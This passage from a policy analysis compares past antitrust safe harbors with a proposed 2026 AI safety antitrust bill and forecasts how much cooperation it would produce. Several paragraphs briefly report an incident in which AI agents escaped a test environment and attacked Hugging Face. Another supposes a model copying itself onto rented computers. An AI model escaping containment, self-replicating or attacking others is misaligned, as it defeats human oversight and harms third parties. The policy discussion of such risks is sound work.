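| Joint research, 1984 | Rule of reason; single damages if filed | Low for small ventures, higher for industry-wide ones | Short public notice | Grants for some | Not required | 1,046 ventures through 2012 | Some, from a survey of participants |
| Joint production, 1993 | Same, with conditions | Higher than for research, but few challenges | Short public notice | Grants for some joint projects | Not required | Three ventures in the first years | None found |
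| Export certificates, 1982 | Near-immunity for approved conduct | Low for most small exporters | Application and yearly updates | None for certificate holders | Not required | 57 holders in two years | Weak; about half of holders were new |
| Television, 1990 | Exemption for guidelines only, for three years | Moderate, after earlier lawsuits | None | None | Senator's pressure | Unused for two years, then major networks and independent stations | Joint guidelines; effect on programs unclear |
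| Section 708, Korean War | Immunity | Probably low for military goods | Government approval | Military contracts | Strong | 30 agreements in the first year | Unknown |
| Section 708, shipping | Defense in court | High if lines divide routes | Supervised meetings, periodic renewal | Possible military business | Strong | Two lasting agreements | Unknown |
| Section 708, pandemic | Defense in court | High if firms divide customers | Months of approvals | None for joining | Strong | One agreement, six plans | Little |
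| Section 708, nuclear fuel | Defense in court | High if firms discuss orders | Almost a year of approvals | None for joining | Strong | Number of members not published | Too early to tell |
| Cyber threats, 2015 | Automatic exemption | Low after the 2014 statement | None | Free federal system | Optional | No register | No visible fall during the 2025 lapse |

Holders of export certificates complained mostly about exchange rates and prices, which suggests that practical obstacles mattered more than antitrust law. But Title IV of the law that created the certificates protected exporters automatically, so these complaints don't show whether exporters had never worried about antitrust liability or had stopped worrying because of Title IV.

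The pandemic agreement better supports the claim that relief was too slow and costly, although the distributors' informal coalition did part of the work without that relief. The nuclear fuel consortium may be a better test of section 708 because slow approval matters less there. Shipping has no period without protection to use as a comparison.

The Korean War agreements fit the view that firms cooperate more when legal relief is stronger. But the government combined immunity with large contracts and a strong effort to bring firms together, so the effects of the three cannot be separated. The television case does not fit any of the positions neatly, because political pressure explains the timing of the networks' response better than the exemption does. The networks might still have done more under a law that also protected enforcement of the guidelines.

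The lapse of the cybersecurity exemption does not show whether practical obstacles or legal reassurance mattered more. Companies may have kept sharing information because they had never needed the exemption, or because it had reassured their lawyers ten years earlier.

The case that legal reassurance increased cooperation is strongest for joint research, because the legal doubts were real in the early 1980s and much of the protection was automatic. Later evidence suggests that money and foreign competition mattered more, since the registrations that Link and colleagues studied varied with both. Link's survey suggests that at least some ventures depended on the act, but its question was ambiguous, so the number is uncertain. Many joint production ventures did not register, which shows that companies could manage without filing, though the automatic rule of reason may still have helped them.

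Low uptake alone is therefore poor evidence that the law was unimportant. Companies' guarded behavior inside their ventures and the exporters' complaints about prices are better evidence that practical obstacles stopped more cooperation than antitrust law did. The law may still have stopped a smaller number of projects, including some large ones.

### A study that could decide the matter

A decisive study would have to start with proposed projects, because registers leave out the ones companies abandon. Companies would record each proposal, its expected benefit and its practical problems before their lawyers reviewed it, then add the lawyers' advice. Researchers would then follow all the projects, registered or not. Confidentiality would be a serious difficulty, since companies would be reporting plans they did not want competitors to see.

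The researchers would also need a change that affected legal risk but not the value of the projects, as the new leniency policy did in Sovinsky's study. The withdrawal of the federal guidelines on competitor cooperation in December 2024 might be such a change. Groups with less than 20 percent of the affected markets lost an assurance that larger groups had never had. If legal risk matters, new projects should have declined more among groups just below 20 percent than among those just above it. But companies can dispute how to define a market, which would make it harder to tell which groups were below 20 percent, and the loss of nonbinding guidance is a weak test of what an exemption would do.

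A randomized trial would better distinguish the three positions. Congress could authorize the agencies to assign proposed projects by lottery to one of four groups. The first would get nothing, the second a letter explaining existing protections, the third a binding exemption, and the fourth a grant or help protecting trade secrets. If practical obstacles matter most, the grant or trade-secret help should add the most projects and the exemption few. If earlier relief was too weak, the exemption should add many projects and the letter few. If companies mainly need reassurance, the letter should add almost as many projects as the exemption. Adding a fifth group that received both the exemption and the grant would show whether the two work better together.

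The trial would need about 390 projects in each of its four groups, or roughly 1,560 in total, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 40 to 50 percent in the share of projects that go ahead, at the usual 5 percent significance level. No record in the table is that large. Even the 1984 act's register has only 1,046 ventures, and it doesn't include projects that companies decided against.

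## What the record predicts for an AI safety safe harbor

Congress has to decide on a safe harbor for AI safety without a trial of that kind. The main proposal, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, has some support in both parties. Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, and Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides led a matching House bill. The House bill soon had five Republican and four Democratic cosponsors, according to AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026).

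### The bill, the waiver request and possible guidance

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would protect companies that exchange information or assistance, including software, hardware, data and staff, about certain AI security risks. It would also protect agreements between companies to delay or limit the training, development or release of AI, if the companies first sent written notice to the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division. The listed risks include theft or copying of models by foreign adversaries, help with chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber weapons, damage to critical infrastructure, and AI that escapes human control.

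Among the sponsors, Representative Whitesides's office calls this protection a statutory exemption, Senator Banks's office (2026) calls it a safe harbor, and Senator Schiff's office (2026), in a summary of the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, calls it an affirmative defense. Schiff's term is the most precise, because a company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that no more than "an insubstantial part" of its conduct served any other purpose. The bill would revive the good-faith requirement that Congress dropped from the Defense Production Act in 1991 as too difficult, and add a test of exclusive purpose.

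Once a company proved its defense, the Attorney General could stop the conduct only by showing that it would probably increase the listed AI risks overall. Harm to competition would not be enough. An earlier draft, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Latta offered in June, left the agencies more power. Companies planning a delay would also have had to notify the FTC, and either agency could have gone to court if it judged that they were "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts."

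It is unclear whether any of this will become law in 2026. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow AI exemption in the annual defense bill earlier in the year. But a Senate vote to begin debating that bill failed 50 to 46 in July, MeriTalk reported. In mid-November *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (The Legal 500, 2026) still described the bill's future as uncertain, and on December 1 lawmakers were negotiating over what else to attach to it, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If the current Congress doesn't act, the sponsors will have to start again in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. The idea would probably return, since Whitesides co-chairs a new House caucus on AI safety.

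Dario Amodei's request is separate from the bill. In his September essay, he wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations," as quoted in The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. If he meant a promise by the agencies not to sue, customers and rivals could still sue. The broad exemption that AI companies were seeking by October would also allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig.

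The government might instead offer guidance. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said in September that the administration was considering whether to update its guidelines on sharing cyber threat information to cover AI, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. The antitrust agencies have also asked the public what should replace the general guidelines they withdrew in 2024, according to the Department of Justice's *Agencies Launch Joint Public Inquiry for Consideration of Guidance on Collaborations*.

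Woodward promised a meeting to any frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable AI models) that had a concern, and said on September 17 that none had asked for one. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson was more hostile. He said that, in his personal opinion, "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies seeking both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, because the combination could shield them from new competitors. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver and said his company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to a few large companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver." Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

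### Four forecasts

The forecasts below count five American frontier developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX. They assume that Congress passes the July text, except those about government-convened agreements, which need no new law. The forecasts are judgments, because no precedent gives a rate that applies directly to AI.

| Kind of cooperation | Closest precedent | Expected uptake within two years | Additional cooperation | What would raise it |
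|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat information | 2015 cybersecurity act | Four or five developers | Small, mostly faster and more detailed warnings | Automatic protection, and a duty to contribute |
| Joint safety research and testing | 1984 research act | One to three projects, mostly between two companies | One project at most | A neutral tester and outside money |
| Government-convened agreement | Section 708 of the Defense Production Act | Nearly every company invited | Little, unless there is an emergency | An agreement signed before the emergency |
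| Agreed slowdown | Television violence exemption | One loose agreement at most | Probably none | Independent monitoring and a credible threat of regulation |

### Sharing threat information

When the protections of the 2015 cybersecurity act lapsed for six weeks, sharing did not visibly fall. At least three of the five AI developers are already discussing safety with each other, and AI developers take part in the GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026), a monthly policy newsletter. Most developers would therefore use a new safe harbor for sharing, but they would share much of the same information without it.

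The 2015 act probably already covers some AI threats. If a thief uses a stolen password to reach a company's model files, the internet address behind the login is an ordinary sign of a cyberattack. It is less clear whether the act covers distillation attacks, in which an outsider sends a model a very large number of questions and trains a copy on the answers, because the developer may see only a paying customer.

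The legal worry is reasonable here, because if several developers identified the same suspicious customer and all closed its accounts, the customer could call it a boycott. The bill's sharing provision would let developers exchange information, but it does not permit boycotts. A cautious lawyer might still tell each developer to decide alone whether to close the account. The bill could therefore lead to better warnings about distillation without much joint action against it.

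Just Security argues that AI companies need to cooperate on security quickly and flexibly. If so, the 2015 act's automatic exemption and quick dismissal of lawsuits would suit them better than a defense they may have to prove in court years later. Members should also have to contribute, as private sharing groups can already require.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* would instead require developers that claim the safe harbor to regularly release versions of their models that anyone can download, after independent risk evaluations. This might be good for competition, but it would make the safe harbor burdensome to use, and developers hold back such releases partly because they fear distillation. If they value legal protection for sharing as little as the cybersecurity record suggests, most would probably forgo the safe harbor and go on sharing informally.

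### Joint research and testing

Joint safety research already qualifies for protection under the 1984 research act, so the effect of a new safe harbor depends on whether it would let developers do something they now avoid.

The most obvious form of cooperation that a safe harbor could encourage is testing each other's unreleased models, which OpenAI and Anthropic left out of their joint evaluation in 2025. Lawfare argues that fear of enforcement can deter such cooperation. This is plausible here because testing could reveal details of a competitor's next product, which antitrust lawyers especially want their clients to avoid learning. Anthropic has said that clearer antitrust treatment "would help determine whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards," according to the International Center for Law & Economics, but that statement doesn't commit it to such testing if the rules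 become clearer.

The July bill would protect joint testing for the listed risks, but companies would have to show that their research served almost no purpose except reducing those risks. Under the rule of reason, companies do best to show that their research leads to better products, but the same evidence could hurt them under the bill. For example, research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably might reduce the chance of losing control of it and also make it easier to sell.

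Trade secrets are likely to block more projects than antitrust law does. To protect those secrets, an independent laboratory could test two rivals' unreleased models and tell each company only about its own. Rivals in earlier research consortia outsourced joint work for much the same reason. If the federal grants of the 1990s encouraged joint ventures as much as the filings suggest, a public grant to pay for the laboratory might lead to more projects than legal protection would.

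### Government-convened agreements

Officials could already propose a voluntary agreement with AI developers under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, because the Act counts protecting critical infrastructure as national defense. Most of the companies they invited would probably join, because they would want to know what officials were planning and would not want to leave their competitors to advise the government alone.

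Most of the meetings would probably produce little additional cooperation, as with the pandemic committees, but an emergency could be different. If a model copied itself onto rented computers around the country, its developer might need cloud companies and competitors to cut off certain customers immediately. Section 708 could protect these companies against both antitrust claims and suits for breach of contract, while the July bill covers only antitrust.

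That protection would be useful only if it existed before an emergency, because approval took months even in the pandemic. A useful AI agreement would set out who may request a shutdown, who has to respond, and how the companies will rehearse it. The Attorney General must also consult the FTC's chair, so Ferguson's views could matter. He might have fewer objections to an emergency plan than to one about the pace of development.

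An October bill takes a lighter approach. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to work with AI companies on voluntary standards for preventing distillation and to set up a roundtable on AI in cyber defense, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. If Congress passed this bill but not the antitrust one, researchers could better judge how much the government can achieve just by bringing companies together.

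### An agreed slowdown

Antitrust law is a more serious obstacle here, because a joint promise to slow down might be illegal per se. But the television precedent is discouraging. Broadcasters left their exemption unused for two years, then wrote vague guidelines that each network applied to itself. AI developers might also announce shared principles for delaying dangerous models but each decide for itself when they applied.

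The July bill goes further than the television exemption because it would protect an actual agreement to delay. Developers would still need a reason to keep the agreement. Suppose a developer could gain $500 million by secretly continuing to train its next model while its rivals waited. Let *p* be the chance that the others find out, and *F* what the developer loses if they do. Cheating pays unless

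*pF* > $500 million.

If the others have a one-in-four chance of finding out, *F* must be more than $2 billion. The figures are invented, but they illustrate the limits of a safe harbor. It lowers the legal risk of signing, but it does not make cheating easier to detect, and it raises *F* only if companies can safely punish a cheater. The bill does not expressly authorize such punishment. Its ban on boycotts applies only to the sharing provision, so a penalty might be defensible, but few lawyers would want their client to be the first to test this in court.

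Part of Amodei's proposal addresses the first problem. Holland & Knight describe its first step as giving independent evaluators, from organizations such as Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), ongoing access to each company's internal systems and training. A company can do this without an agreement with its rivals. If evaluators could also confirm publicly that a company had paused, *p* would rise, and an agreement would be more likely to last. A credible threat of regulation would help too, since such a threat influenced the broadcasters more than their exemption did.

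The bill's exclusive-purpose test may cause the most trouble for a slowdown, which is the conduct that most needs protection. Delaying a large training run saves money, at least temporarily, and an agreement that also held back smaller companies could protect the leaders' position. A plaintiff would argue that these benefits were more than an insubstantial part of the agreement's purpose.

### Where the precedents fit poorly

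Counts of joint projects mean little when there are so few frontier AI developers. Five companies can form 10 pairs and 26 groups of two or more. An increase from two joint projects to three would be a 50 percent rise, but it could easily be chance. One test involving all five companies might also matter more than several between pairs. For AI, examining what the companies did together is therefore more useful than counting their filings.

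The precedents for information sharing also provide little evidence about a slowdown. Before the 2025 lapse, the antitrust agencies had called technical warnings harmless, but no agency has given similar assurance about slowing AI development. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* places discussions of release timing, training investment and the pace of innovation closer to what antitrust law forbids. A company willing to share threat data without legal protection might still refuse to sign a slowdown agreement without it.

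The companies' attitude is different too. A senator had to ask the television industry for restraint, but Amodei asked for a slower pace himself, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk backed him the same day, according to Holland & Knight. That makes it more likely that companies would use a safe harbor. But asking for one commits a company to little, and a leading company loses less if everyone slows down than if it slows down alone. OpenAI gave stronger evidence of willingness when it paused some of its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in July. The pause also shows that a developer can slow down without an agreement, at least for a time.

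Some legal risks would remain under any American safe harbor. The bill expressly preserves private suits over conduct it does not cover, and a company could spend years in court arguing that its conduct was covered. Mondaq warns that aggressive private plaintiffs may sue AI companies over safety measures even if regulators are satisfied. Congress also cannot change foreign antitrust law. A delay that is lawful in California could still break the law in Europe or Canada, so a company that sells in these markets would need legal advice on each. Holland & Knight also mentions risks involving directors' duties to shareholders, trade secrets and state AI laws.

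### Why AI might differ, and why it might not

The best argument that AI will differ is that earlier safe harbors mostly covered cooperation that was already fairly safe legally or not very valuable. An agreement to slow AI development might be extremely valuable to the participants but carry a high risk of liability. If so, removing the legal risk could change whether companies cooperate, as it could for the projects firms were hesitant about in the earlier model. There are also so few AI companies involved that their chief executives could meet in one room, which exporters could never have done.

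The July attack also gave developers a common reason to act. According to Holland & Knight, about 1,200 AI agents escaped a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face. Another such incident could bring lawsuits or strict regulation on the whole industry, including companies that had been careful. A safe harbor might work even if companies were partly using legal risk as an excuse not to cooperate. In a 2026 release from Senator Schiff's office, Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports the bill, said that companies able to coordinate without legal risk would "lose the excuse for staying silent."

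On the other hand, developers have so far cooperated where the law probably allows it and have done little to test its limits. Miller thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests. According to Mondaq, former officials Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter also doubted the need for an exemption, although they had led the antitrust agencies under a different president. No developer had asked for a meeting by September 17, but this is weaker evidence because Amodei's essay was only five days old and companies had approached regulators by early October.

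Commercial rivalry may also be stronger in AI than in most of the earlier cases, and a safe harbor would not reduce it. A developer with a lead of a few months could lose it by showing a competitor how its next model works. Developers outside the United States, including Chinese ones, would not be bound by an American agreement and would have time to catch up if it delayed American developers.

The second case is more convincing for sharing and testing, where companies already have legal options they have not fully used. For a slowdown, the legal risk is serious, which supports the first case. But companies that could legally agree to slow down would also have to trust each other to keep the agreement, and the television record gives little reason to expect that without outside monitoring.

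### Signs that a safe harbor is working

If Congress passes the bill, some evidence of additional cooperation should appear within a year or two:

- Developers begin projects within a year that their lawyers had previously blocked. This would be the most direct evidence, but companies would need dated legal advice from before the law to prove it. An independent auditor could hold sealed copies.
- Two or more developers test an unreleased model together. If they say that the new law made the test possible, they should be able to point to the earlier plan and the objection that stopped it.
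- Joint work grows faster on the listed risks than on safety problems the bill leaves out, such as chatbots that harm teenagers' mental health. If both grow equally, the cause is probably something else.
- Developers outside the talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google start to take part.
- Less time passes between one developer's discovery of an attack and the others' response.
- Companies notify the Justice Department of a planned delay, carry it out, and let outsiders verify it.

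The public might never learn about those notices, because the bill exempts them from public-records requests and lets the department use them only in deciding whether to seek a court order. Congress could require a public yearly count of the notices that gives the length of each delay and the number of companies involved, but not their names. Congress should also ask whether prices rose during a delay and whether smaller developers had a chance to object, since a delay that improves safety could also restrict competition as a cartel would.

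If the bill failed and developers still tested each other's unreleased models in 2027, antitrust risk was probably not what had stopped them before. If they instead made detailed plans and dropped them on their lawyers' advice, the next Congress would have specific examples of antitrust risk deterring cooperation, which the Justice Department could not give in 1984.
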